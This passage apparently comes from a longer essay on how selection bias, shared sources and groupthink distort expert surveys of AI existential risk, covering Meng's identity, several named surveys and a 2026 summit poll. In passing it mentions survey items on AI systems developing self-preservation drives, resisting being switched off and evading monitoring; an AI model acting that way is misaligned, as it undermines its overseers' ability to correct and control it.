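Suppose a population of 1,000 experts contains 300 who put the risk at 25% on average and 700 who put it at 4%. The average over everyone is

$$0.3 \times 25\% + 0.7 \times 4\% = 10.3\%$$

The modeller invites them all. The worried group replies at a rate of 40% and the others at 10%, so the panel has 120 worried members and 70 others. Its average is

$$\frac{120 \times 25\% + 70 \times 4\%}{190} \approx 17.3\%$$

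The panel's figure is two-thirds higher than the population's, even though the modeller invited everyone and nobody lied or changed their mind. If the response rates were reversed, the panel's average would be about 6%.

The result depends only on the ratio between the two groups' chances of reaching the panel, which here is four to one. Moderate differences at several stages can produce this ratio. If the worried group were 32% more likely than the others to get past each of five stages, from choosing the field to finishing the survey, they would be four times as likely to get past all five. A stage that favours the other group would lower the ratio. If worried people were also half as likely to agree to give a number, the ratio would fall to two to one and the panel's average to 13.7%.

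Müller and Bostrom's survey shows a similar pattern. It asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist and to estimate the probability that its long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe. Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence had the highest response rate, 65%, and the highest average estimate, 24%. Among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 49% responded, and their average was 18%. Among the most-cited AI researchers, 29% responded, and their average was 8%. Among members of a Greek AI association, 10% responded, and their average was 6%.

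The general-intelligence attendees were a fifth of the people asked but 42% of those who replied, which pulled up the published overall average of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people asked would have given an average of about 12%. This does not show that worry made people reply, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences with the high response rates, so those attendees knew who was writing to them. The figures also don't show whether the more worried members of each group were more likely to reply.

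### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the error that selection causes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the difference between the average of a sample and the average of its population as a product of three terms:

$$\text{panel average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

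- *ρ* (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and opinion. To calculate it, one would give each person a 1 for answering or a 0 for not answering and correlate these with everyone's estimates. It is positive if people with high estimates are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely, and zero if answering has no linear relation to opinion.
- *f* is the fraction of the population that answered.
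- *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, a measure of how widely people's estimates spread around the average.

The identity follows from simple algebra. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Answering is recorded as one or zero, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1−*f*)), and dividing this by *f* gives the middle term. Meng makes no assumption about how people entered the sample, so the identity applies to volunteers as well as to a random draw.

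Suppose 60 people answer out of 1,000, the correlation is 0.1 and opinions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then *f* is 0.06, and

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.94}{0.06}} \times 20 \approx 7.9 \text{ points}$$

If the population's average is 10.3%, the panel will report about 18.2%, which is 7.9 percentage points too high. The typical error of a random sample is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so a random sample of about six people would be as accurate as these 60 volunteers.

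A correlation as small as 0.1 is easy to produce. In the population of 300 worried experts and 700 others, suppose everyone gives exactly their group's average. The correlation will be about 0.1 if 29 of the worried experts and 31 of the others reply. Their response rates are then about 10% and 4%, a difference that few modellers would notice.

### Why more volunteers do not help

A modeller would usually report the panel of 60 with a margin of error of about 5 points, giving a range from 13% to 23%, which excludes the population's true average of 10.3%. Like the Delphi study's intervals, this margin measures only chance variation. It is calculated only from the spread of the answers and the number of people who gave them, so it cannot account for a shift in the whole sample.

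Recruiting more volunteers narrows the margin of error but doesn't necessarily move the average closer to the truth. In the two-group example, suppose reminders double both response rates, to 80% and 20%. The panel grows from 190 to 380 people, but its average is still 17.3%. The larger *f* makes the identity's middle term smaller, but the correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.57, which exactly cancels the reduction. The correlation rises because a person's group now better predicts whether they answered.

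Even if the correlation stayed the same, the confidence interval would still miss the population's average. With 250 volunteers from the population of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1, the error falls to 3.5 points, but the usual margin falls to 2.5. Meng shows that the error is always *ρ* × √(*N*−1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, where *N* is the size of the population. Here that is about 3.2 standard errors, however many people volunteer, while the conventional 95% interval extends only about two on either side of the estimate.

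Xiao-Li Meng's main example is a survey before the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. Because the electorate is so large, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Surveys of vaccination in India during 2021 had a similar problem. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two of them with official records. The one with about 25,000 respondents was less accurate than the one with about 2,700.

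Populations of AI experts are far smaller than electorates, so the same correlation causes a smaller error relative to the standard error. In a population of 1,000, a correlation of 0.005 would cause an error of less than a fifth of a standard error, which is too small to matter to a modeller. However, Trump's supporters had no obvious reason to avoid a survey about politics in general, whereas concern about AI risk is a direct reason to answer a survey about it, so the correlation in an expert panel could easily be much larger.

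The identity covers only errors caused by who answers. Meng assumes that the recorded answers can be trusted, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises his framework as a limited guide to surveys because it leaves out other sources of error. In the Harvard survey, for example, the audience gave estimates before and after a talk arguing that AI poses an existential risk, and some people may have felt pressure to raise theirs. A panel can include everyone in the population and still be wrong about their opinions if the question is confusing or people say what they think the modeller wants to hear.

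### What the modeller cannot observe

A modeller can't calculate the correlation from the panel's answers alone, because there are no answers from people outside the panel to compare them with. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, and Meng suggests using past elections to judge what values are plausible for the next one. AI risk modellers can't do the same, because no event will reveal what every AI expert thought about catastrophe in a given year.

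One alternative is to follow up with some of the people who did not reply. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI to arrive later than respondents did, but they acknowledged that three replies were too few to settle the question. They did not report what the three thought about catastrophe. People who answer only after a third or fourth request may also differ from the 25 who still did not answer.

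Failing that, a modeller can try several values for the correlation. For 60 respondents out of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.05 makes the panel's average 4 points too high, and one of 0.2 makes it 16 points too high. Negative correlations make it too low by the same amounts. This shows that even weak selection can change the estimate, though it doesn't measure the actual bias.

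All of this assumes a population of 1,000 AI experts, but there is no agreed definition of who counts as one. Field accepted anyone who had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it professionally for a year. The Delphi study's entry rules favoured people who work on AI risk. These standards define populations that differ in size, average opinion and spread of opinion, so the same 60 answers would have a different error for each. For example, a panel average of 18% might exactly match the average among AI safety staff but be far too high for machine-learning engineers.

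The modeller has to choose the population based on what the estimate is for, and that choice can't be derived from statistics. In Meng's identity, "error" means distance from the average opinion of the chosen population, not from the true risk, and that population may itself be wrong about the risk.

### Specialists in the philosophy of religion

Philosophers have argued about a similar gap between specialists and their colleagues. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. A modeller who used the specialists to estimate the share of philosophers who believe in God would overestimate it by about 60 percentage points, although this does not show that the specialists are wrong about God.

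The philosopher Feser (2009) takes such figures as evidence for theism, because the people most likely to know what they are talking about overwhelmingly believe. He cites the atheist philosopher Quentin Smith, who thought most of his fellow naturalists lacked adequate justification for their view. Many people in AI safety could make the same argument about AI risk, since those who have studied the arguments longest tend to be worried.

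Believers may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion in the first place. De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising. Of the 85 theists, only 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Across the whole sample, 12.2% had moved from belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 9.4% had moved the other way.

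These figures suggest that studying the arguments did not produce the theist majority, because most of the theists seem to have believed already and slightly more people lost their faith than found it. The figures are not conclusive, because De Cruz's respondents were also self-selected. She recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, and her survey would miss anyone who lost their faith and then left the field. Some theists may also have tested their beliefs seriously and kept them for good reasons. About one in six respondents said their religious views had become better grounded or more sophisticated.

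De Cruz concludes that factors with no bearing on the truth, such as upbringing, definitely influence philosophers of religion, and tentatively concludes that this should worry them. Selection by such factors doesn't affect how strong the believers' arguments are, but it makes the number of believers poor evidence, because there would be about as many of them whether their arguments were good or bad.

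The comparison with AI risk is imperfect because few people grow up in families that believe in AI takeover. Members of the AI safety community are more likely to have met the arguments as adults and joined because they found them persuasive. Their agreement is then better evidence than agreement among people raised in a faith, although Trammell's filter still applies. A modeller could put De Cruz's question to a panel by asking what each member believed before entering the field and what changed their mind. If most started out unconcerned and raised their estimates as they learned more, that would support the view that the community knows something others do not. The modeller would also need to ask people who studied the same arguments and left, who are missing from a panel of current staff.

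## What comparisons between expert groups show

People who work on AI safety may give high risk estimates because worried people join the field, or because the work teaches them something that others have missed. If knowledge explains the estimates, outsiders should become more worried as they learn the arguments, and the community should be better than other groups at forecasting events that can be checked. If selection explains them, we should see neither.

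Expert groups give very different estimates of AI risk. The median was 25% among leaders in work on existential risk at a 2026 summit, about 5% among authors at a leading AI conference, and less than 0.5% among superforecasters. The questions covered different outcomes and periods, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of the more than fiftyfold gap between the highest and lowest medians.

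### Authors at leading AI venues

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The group's blog had not published them by January 2026, when the 2023 results were still the latest available.

For that edition, Grace and her colleagues wrote to every author whose address they could find from six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of roughly 15%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders.

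The survey asked about extinction in four ways.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 5% |

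Every respondent was meant to answer the question in the last row and one of the other three, assigned at random. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so ruin by that route cannot be more likely than ruin by any route. Yet the narrower question had the higher median answer. Because the versions were assigned at random, the wording is the most likely cause. Mentioning loss of control may have helped people imagine how the outcome could happen. A modeller choosing a parameter should not read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

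Answers also varied widely around the medians. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Worried people may have been more likely to reply. Grace thinks members of the AI safety community probably were, and says a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Her main evidence that this did not drive the result comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest, so the safety community probably made up no more than roughly a tenth of the sample. The median was still 5% among those who had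 thought about it "a little" or "very little", who are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of fear of a danger they had barely considered.

About 95% of the people who answered any questions finished the survey, so few left when they reached the alarming ones. Grace calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would have stayed at 5% even if the 5% who left had been the least worried people in the sample and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped that question.

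None of this evidence shows what the 85% who did not respond think. Grace's calculation implies that at least 55% of respondents answered 5% or more. If people who held that view were just over a fifth more likely to respond than everyone else, they could make up only half of the researchers invited. Any stronger selection could put the median for all invited researchers below 5%. Such a mild effect would be hard to detect. But it would have to operate even among people who had hardly thought about the subject, since their median was the same.

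The team also looked up details of many non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but women made up only a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's figures slightly.

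### The survey's critics

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers object to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He complained that for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the questions but later regretted it because they did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

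The effect of refusals like Dietterich's can be estimated. According to Grace, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions, or roughly 500, left without answering any. If all 500 would have answered less than 5%, including them would lower the share of answers at 5% or more from at least 55% to at least about 47%, so the median might fall just below 5%. This estimate leaves out people who recognised the survey from earlier years and deleted the email. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only twelve replied, two of whom said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research.

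Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sampling frame for omitting the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors are also AI experts. She had ignored her own invitation because she generally does not reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that other busy senior people had done the same, and that the respondents were therefore disproportionately junior.

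Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding, part of which came from backers of effective altruism. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought and that she had written up the counterarguments to the case for extinction. In her later reply to critics, she added that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to reduce nonresponse bias. The survey questions are public, and the funding is a good reason to read them closely.

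Van Erven's complaint is the most serious one for a risk model, because a probability of extinction with no mechanism attached cannot supply the probability for any single step in a chain like Carlsmith's. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace partly agrees, calling the answers rough estimates and saying there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She defends them for a more modest purpose, disproving the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

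The survey also bears on the dispute between selection and knowledge. Respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought produced estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. If learning the arguments were enough to raise people's estimates from 5% to 25%, one would expect a steeper rise. Still, even a great deal of thought is not the same as years of full-time work, so most of the rise might come later. A 5% estimate is also hard to interpret when the respondent can't remember ever thinking about the question. It may just mean "unlikely, but possible".

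### What worries researchers most

A University College London survey gave a very different impression. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the survey's respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9% saw more risks than benefits.

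Grace puts this survey's response rate at 4% and notes that the team appears to have excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She runs a competing survey, so she is not neutral, but the low response rate is a fair concern, for the same reason it is in her own work.

The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. Grace has the impression that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues than about extinction. Open questions elicit the concerns people already have, but even people who have never considered a risk will estimate its probability when asked. Modellers need these estimates, but the London results suggest that many respondents may have put little thought into them.

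Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. A modeller would need the list of people invited and the response rate before relying on the figure. If only 30% of researchers favoured a slowdown, but they were two and a half times as likely as the others to reply, they would still make up a majority of the respondents.

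A policy preference is also different from a probability estimate. One person may want to slow AI development because they see a 2% chance of catastrophe, and another because of what AI is doing to jobs. A modeller can learn little about either person's estimate from the result.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Respondents to these surveys never had to defend their answers to anyone who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, put experts and superforecasters in teams together and paid them for persuading each other. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general.

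Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts throughout. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on such questions the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

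*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the estimates were 12% and about 2%.

Months of argument did little to close the gap. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. A smaller project in 2023 brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find the source of their disagreement, but they still disagreed widely afterwards.

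This is some of the best evidence for selection. If the experts had known facts that the superforecasters lacked, four months should have been long enough to share them. But some knowledge is hard to pass on. An experienced doctor may be right that a patient looks seriously ill and still fail to convince a statistician. Superforecasters might also have dismissed sound arguments because they distrust dramatic predictions. The lack of movement in their views shows that at least one group responded poorly to the other's reasons, but not which one.

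The experts also overlapped with the community whose judgement was in question. About 42% of them said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore did not compare superforecasters with AI experts in general. Many machine learning experts with no interest in existential risk would have had little reason to spend several months taking part.

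The same research also gave a reason to distrust all such numbers. Karger and colleagues gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. Grace doubts that this undermines her own survey. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. She also knows of no replication. The effect can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament, because both groups used the same format, but it makes the absolute level of any group's estimate seem less reliable than the difference between groups.

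### Field's two clusters

Field asked his 111 respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found two clusters of beliefs that tended to occur together. In the first, people who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and knew less about safety research. In the second, people who believed that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

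The clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both, which is sensible if they think the danger is real but the most vocal people exaggerate it.

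The averages for each profession give a better idea of where the disagreement lies.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
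| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the other experts to expect AI systems to have self-preservation drives. The groups disagreed much more about whether an off switch would work and whether today's methods lead to AGI. If this holds in larger samples, recruiting only safety researchers will shift a model's parameters for capability and control more than its parameter for whether AI systems resist being switched off.

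This finding may not hold, because so few safety researchers took part. Their averages on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered them. Most came from Field's own fellowship programme, so they had probably read and discussed much of the same material.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with ideas other than instrumental convergence. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The same was true of 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should first establish its basic concepts.

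That advice assumes that people would worry more if they knew more, but people who are already worried also have a reason to learn the vocabulary. And people can know an idea without recognising the term for it. In the same survey, 43% of the sample were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for fitting a model to its training data, although many of them must do this every week.

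### Who predicted AI progress best

The knowledge explanation has more support where forecasts can be checked. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scored forecasts on the tournament's short-range questions that had been settled by then. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On AI, both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%.

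One of the four concerned a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Both forecasts were far too low, but the experts' was nearly four times as high.

The writer Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern when he scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better, though they also expected too little, while company leaders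 expected slightly too much. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic about progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of the year, and it was 94% by September.

These results make it hard for a modeller to justify discounting AI specialists' views as mere enthusiasm. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at predicting measurable events, but people who knew more about AI beat them on this subject. The results also lend some support to the few safety researchers in Field's sample, who had more faith than other respondents in what existing methods could achieve.

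However, the credit belongs to AI experts in general, most of whom are not in the AI safety community. The median author in Grace's survey, also an AI expert, estimates about 5%. So even if a good record on AI progress earned a group more trust about catastrophe, it would not by itself favour 25% over 5%.

The record also provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because benchmark scores and company revenues all rose quickly during the same few years, for related reasons. A group that habitually gave high numbers for everything to do with AI would have done well over this period, whether or not it understood why.

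### From progress to catastrophe

Rapid progress makes some catastrophes possible, but several other things have to go wrong before one happens. In Carlsmith's chain, progress is most relevant to the first step, whether people can build sufficiently capable AI systems. It is much less relevant to whether those systems will have the wrong goals, whether people will deploy them anyway, or whether anyone will stop them in time.

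Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, based on a 40% chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by 2100 and a 0.95% chance that it causes extinction if it does. If recent progress convinces her that such AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises to 0.95%, which is still less than a third of the experts' 3%. Starting from the same 0.38%, she would reach 3% only if she had originally put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 13%.

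The calculation assumes that her error about progress doesn't affect the later steps, but it might. If AI arrives decades sooner than she expected, governments and companies have less time to prepare, so the chance that it causes extinction should also go up. And if she underestimated progress because she tends to expect the future to resemble the present, the same tendency may have lowered her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

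The tournament's data offer little support for that last idea. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relation between participants' short-term accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. If a single habit of mind caused both errors, the most accurate forecasters should have been more worried than the rest. Company leaders are another reason for caution, because they came close on progress in Todd's scoring, but few people would accept them as neutral judges of how dangerous their own products are.

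Superforecasters are also a selected group, so their low estimates can't serve as an unbiased baseline. They earned the title by answering questions about elections, wars and economies, most of which were settled within a year or so. Predicting little change is often correct on such questions, and tournaments reward people who do it. That habit works well in ordinary times but would mislead forecasters if AI is about to do something without precedent. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had also chosen to spend months on questions about human extinction, and those who declined might have given different answers.

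### Selection and knowledge at different steps

The evidence that AI experts know more is strongest for the parts of a risk model that concern what AI systems will be able to do, and when. AI experts have a better record than superforecasters on these questions, so modellers have good reason to give them more weight. Both groups underestimated progress, however, so it would be sensible to treat the experts' forecasts as too cautious.

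No group has a comparable record on the steps that lead from capable AI to catastrophe, because the catastrophe has not happened and would leave little chance to learn from it if it did. On those steps, the reasons to suspect selection bias are harder to dismiss. Worry about AI is a common motive for entering the field, the groups still disagreed after months of paid debate, and respondents in Grace's survey who had thought hard about the subject were only a little more worried than those who had not. As with the philosophers of religion, this makes the community's agreement weaker evidence than its arguments, but it does not show that the community's estimates are too high.

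AI safety fellowships could provide better evidence because they turn away many applicants who are already interested in the subject. Organisers could ask all applicants for a risk estimate when they apply and again two years later, then compare those who got in with those who narrowly missed. Both groups would have been worried enough to apply, so a larger rise in the fellows' estimates would result from their time in the field rather than from who chose to apply. The rise could still reflect social pressure as well as learning.

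Forecasters could also answer more questions about the middle of the chain, where the answers will be known within a few years. They might estimate how often companies will report that an AI system has evaded its monitoring, or how many will delay a release because of a failed safety test. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from several kinds of expert, could include these questions. If the people most worried about catastrophe were the most accurate on them, that would give a modeller a much better reason to trust their higher estimates than their record on mathematics benchmarks does.

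## Groupthink and shared sources within the community

Suppose a modeller draws fifty biologists by lottery from a profession of a thousand, and all fifty reply. The panel should be a fair sample, but if most biologists learned about AI from one review article that overstates how much a chatbot helps someone grow a dangerous virus, the panel's estimate will be too high. Asking another fifty, or all thousand, would give much the same answer.

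Random selection makes a panel's opinions resemble those of its profession, but the whole profession can still be wrong because its members feel pressure to agree, copy one another or rely on the same sources. People in the AI safety community often share funders, forums and offices, so a modeller has reason to check for these problems even when the response rate is high.

### Janis's account of groupthink

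The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" with *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis argued that President Kennedy's close-knit advisers had come to care more about agreeing than about examining alternatives. They kept their doubts to themselves and took each other's silence for consent. The adviser Arthur Schlesinger had opposed the invasion in a memo but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert privately told him to stop pressing the point.

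The evidence for groupthink theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis worked from cases whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find warning signs in the failures. In Matie Flowers's 1977 laboratory test, teams considered fewer solutions if their leader pushed one early, but how close-knit they were made no clear difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full theory. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newly released records to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than pressure to agree did.

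A modeller should look for signs of groupthink itself, such as panel members holding back objections, rather than infer it just from their friendships. There is some evidence of this behaviour near the AI safety community. Two academics who criticised the methods of existential risk research reported that people had discouraged them from publishing and that they had worried about their funding. One reply expressed regret and offered money for more criticism of this kind, which suggests that attitudes to dissent vary within the community.

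### Information cascades

People can also converge without pressure to agree. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described "informational cascades", in which each person sensibly copies those who spoke earlier and the group stops learning.

Suppose a certain kind of AI failure is not a serious danger, but researchers don't know this and initially consider both answers equally likely. They take turns saying in public whether they think the danger is serious. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own test.

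1. Ana's test happens to give the wrong result, so she says "serious".
2. Ben's test is also wrong, and he says "serious" too.
3. Chloe's test correctly indicates "not serious". But she can infer that Ana's and Ben's tests both pointed the other way, which makes the evidence two to one and the chance of serious danger two in three. She says "serious".
4. Dev's test also indicates "not serious". He realises that Chloe would have said "serious" whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was. He says "serious", and so does everyone after him.

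If 59 researchers speak in turn under these rules, they will settle on the wrong answer about one time in five, even though none of them reasons badly. If all 59 wrote down their own test results before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Real researchers usually give reasons, which makes cascades easier to avoid. If Chloe had added that her own test pointed the other way, Dev would have counted two tests on each side and gone with his own. But this only works when people know where an opinion came from. A newcomer who hears "serious" from Ana, Ben and Chloe at three different lunches may think three tests support it.

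In AI safety, the origin of an opinion is often hard to trace. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews with 17 experts in the field, explains that people share many of their ideas only in conversation, for instance over lunch at an AI lab. A modeller who checks which papers the panellists cite will miss these ideas.

### The 2026 summit survey

A dispute about a survey in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of shared sources from those of selection. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

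The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the result is not strictly an estimate of AI risk. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

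Attendees also said where the community should direct more resources. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state.

The organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum and warned that the respondents were a self-selected group. A commenter named Jan wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, which he associated with two offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He said the organisers gave attendees memos in which some of the most central people in that circle argued for prioritising AI-enabled takeover, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. Jan called this an echo chamber, and guessed that the people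 invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

Ollie Rodriguez, replying for the organisers, agreed that they had selected for certain views, which he thought fair for an event about existential risk, and that some attendees had read the memos before answering. But he thought the memos had less influence than Jan implied. The organisers had recommended some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of their original picks proved less popular. Many attendees would have thought about the question long before, and he believed many had probably answered before reading the memos, though he did not have the full data.

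The votes are weak evidence against Jan's account. If the organisers had invited people who already agreed with the memos, those people would have voted for them. It would be more useful to know when each person answered. If attendees who responded before the memos circulated were just as keen on work against AI-enabled takeover as those who responded later, the memos did not create the consensus. Those attendees might still have picked up the view from the same colleagues months earlier.

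Jan's complaint about the memos applies more to the 43 votes than to the 25% median. The memos he mentioned were about priorities, and he did not suggest that they included estimates of how likely extinction was. The invitation list is more likely to have affected the risk estimate.

Richard Ngo, a former AI safety research engineer, thought that the organisers' reply had missed Jan's point, because several groups care about existential risk without sharing the views of the main circle. He listed five:

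- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and those who share its outlook
- the Pause AI movement
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study the social and political side of AI safety, or how many AI systems interact
- the circle around the AI company Anthropic

One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented, and Ngo did not say that they were absent. He was more concerned that such a large gathering mixed real intellectual leaders with many other people. To test diversity, he suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. He expected the summit to get a medium score.

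Inviting more people from all five groups would not necessarily lower the median. MIRI's researchers tend to give very high estimates, while the academics would probably give lower ones. A panel can leave out many views without its average being clearly too high or too low.

Attendees agreed much more closely on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Each gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

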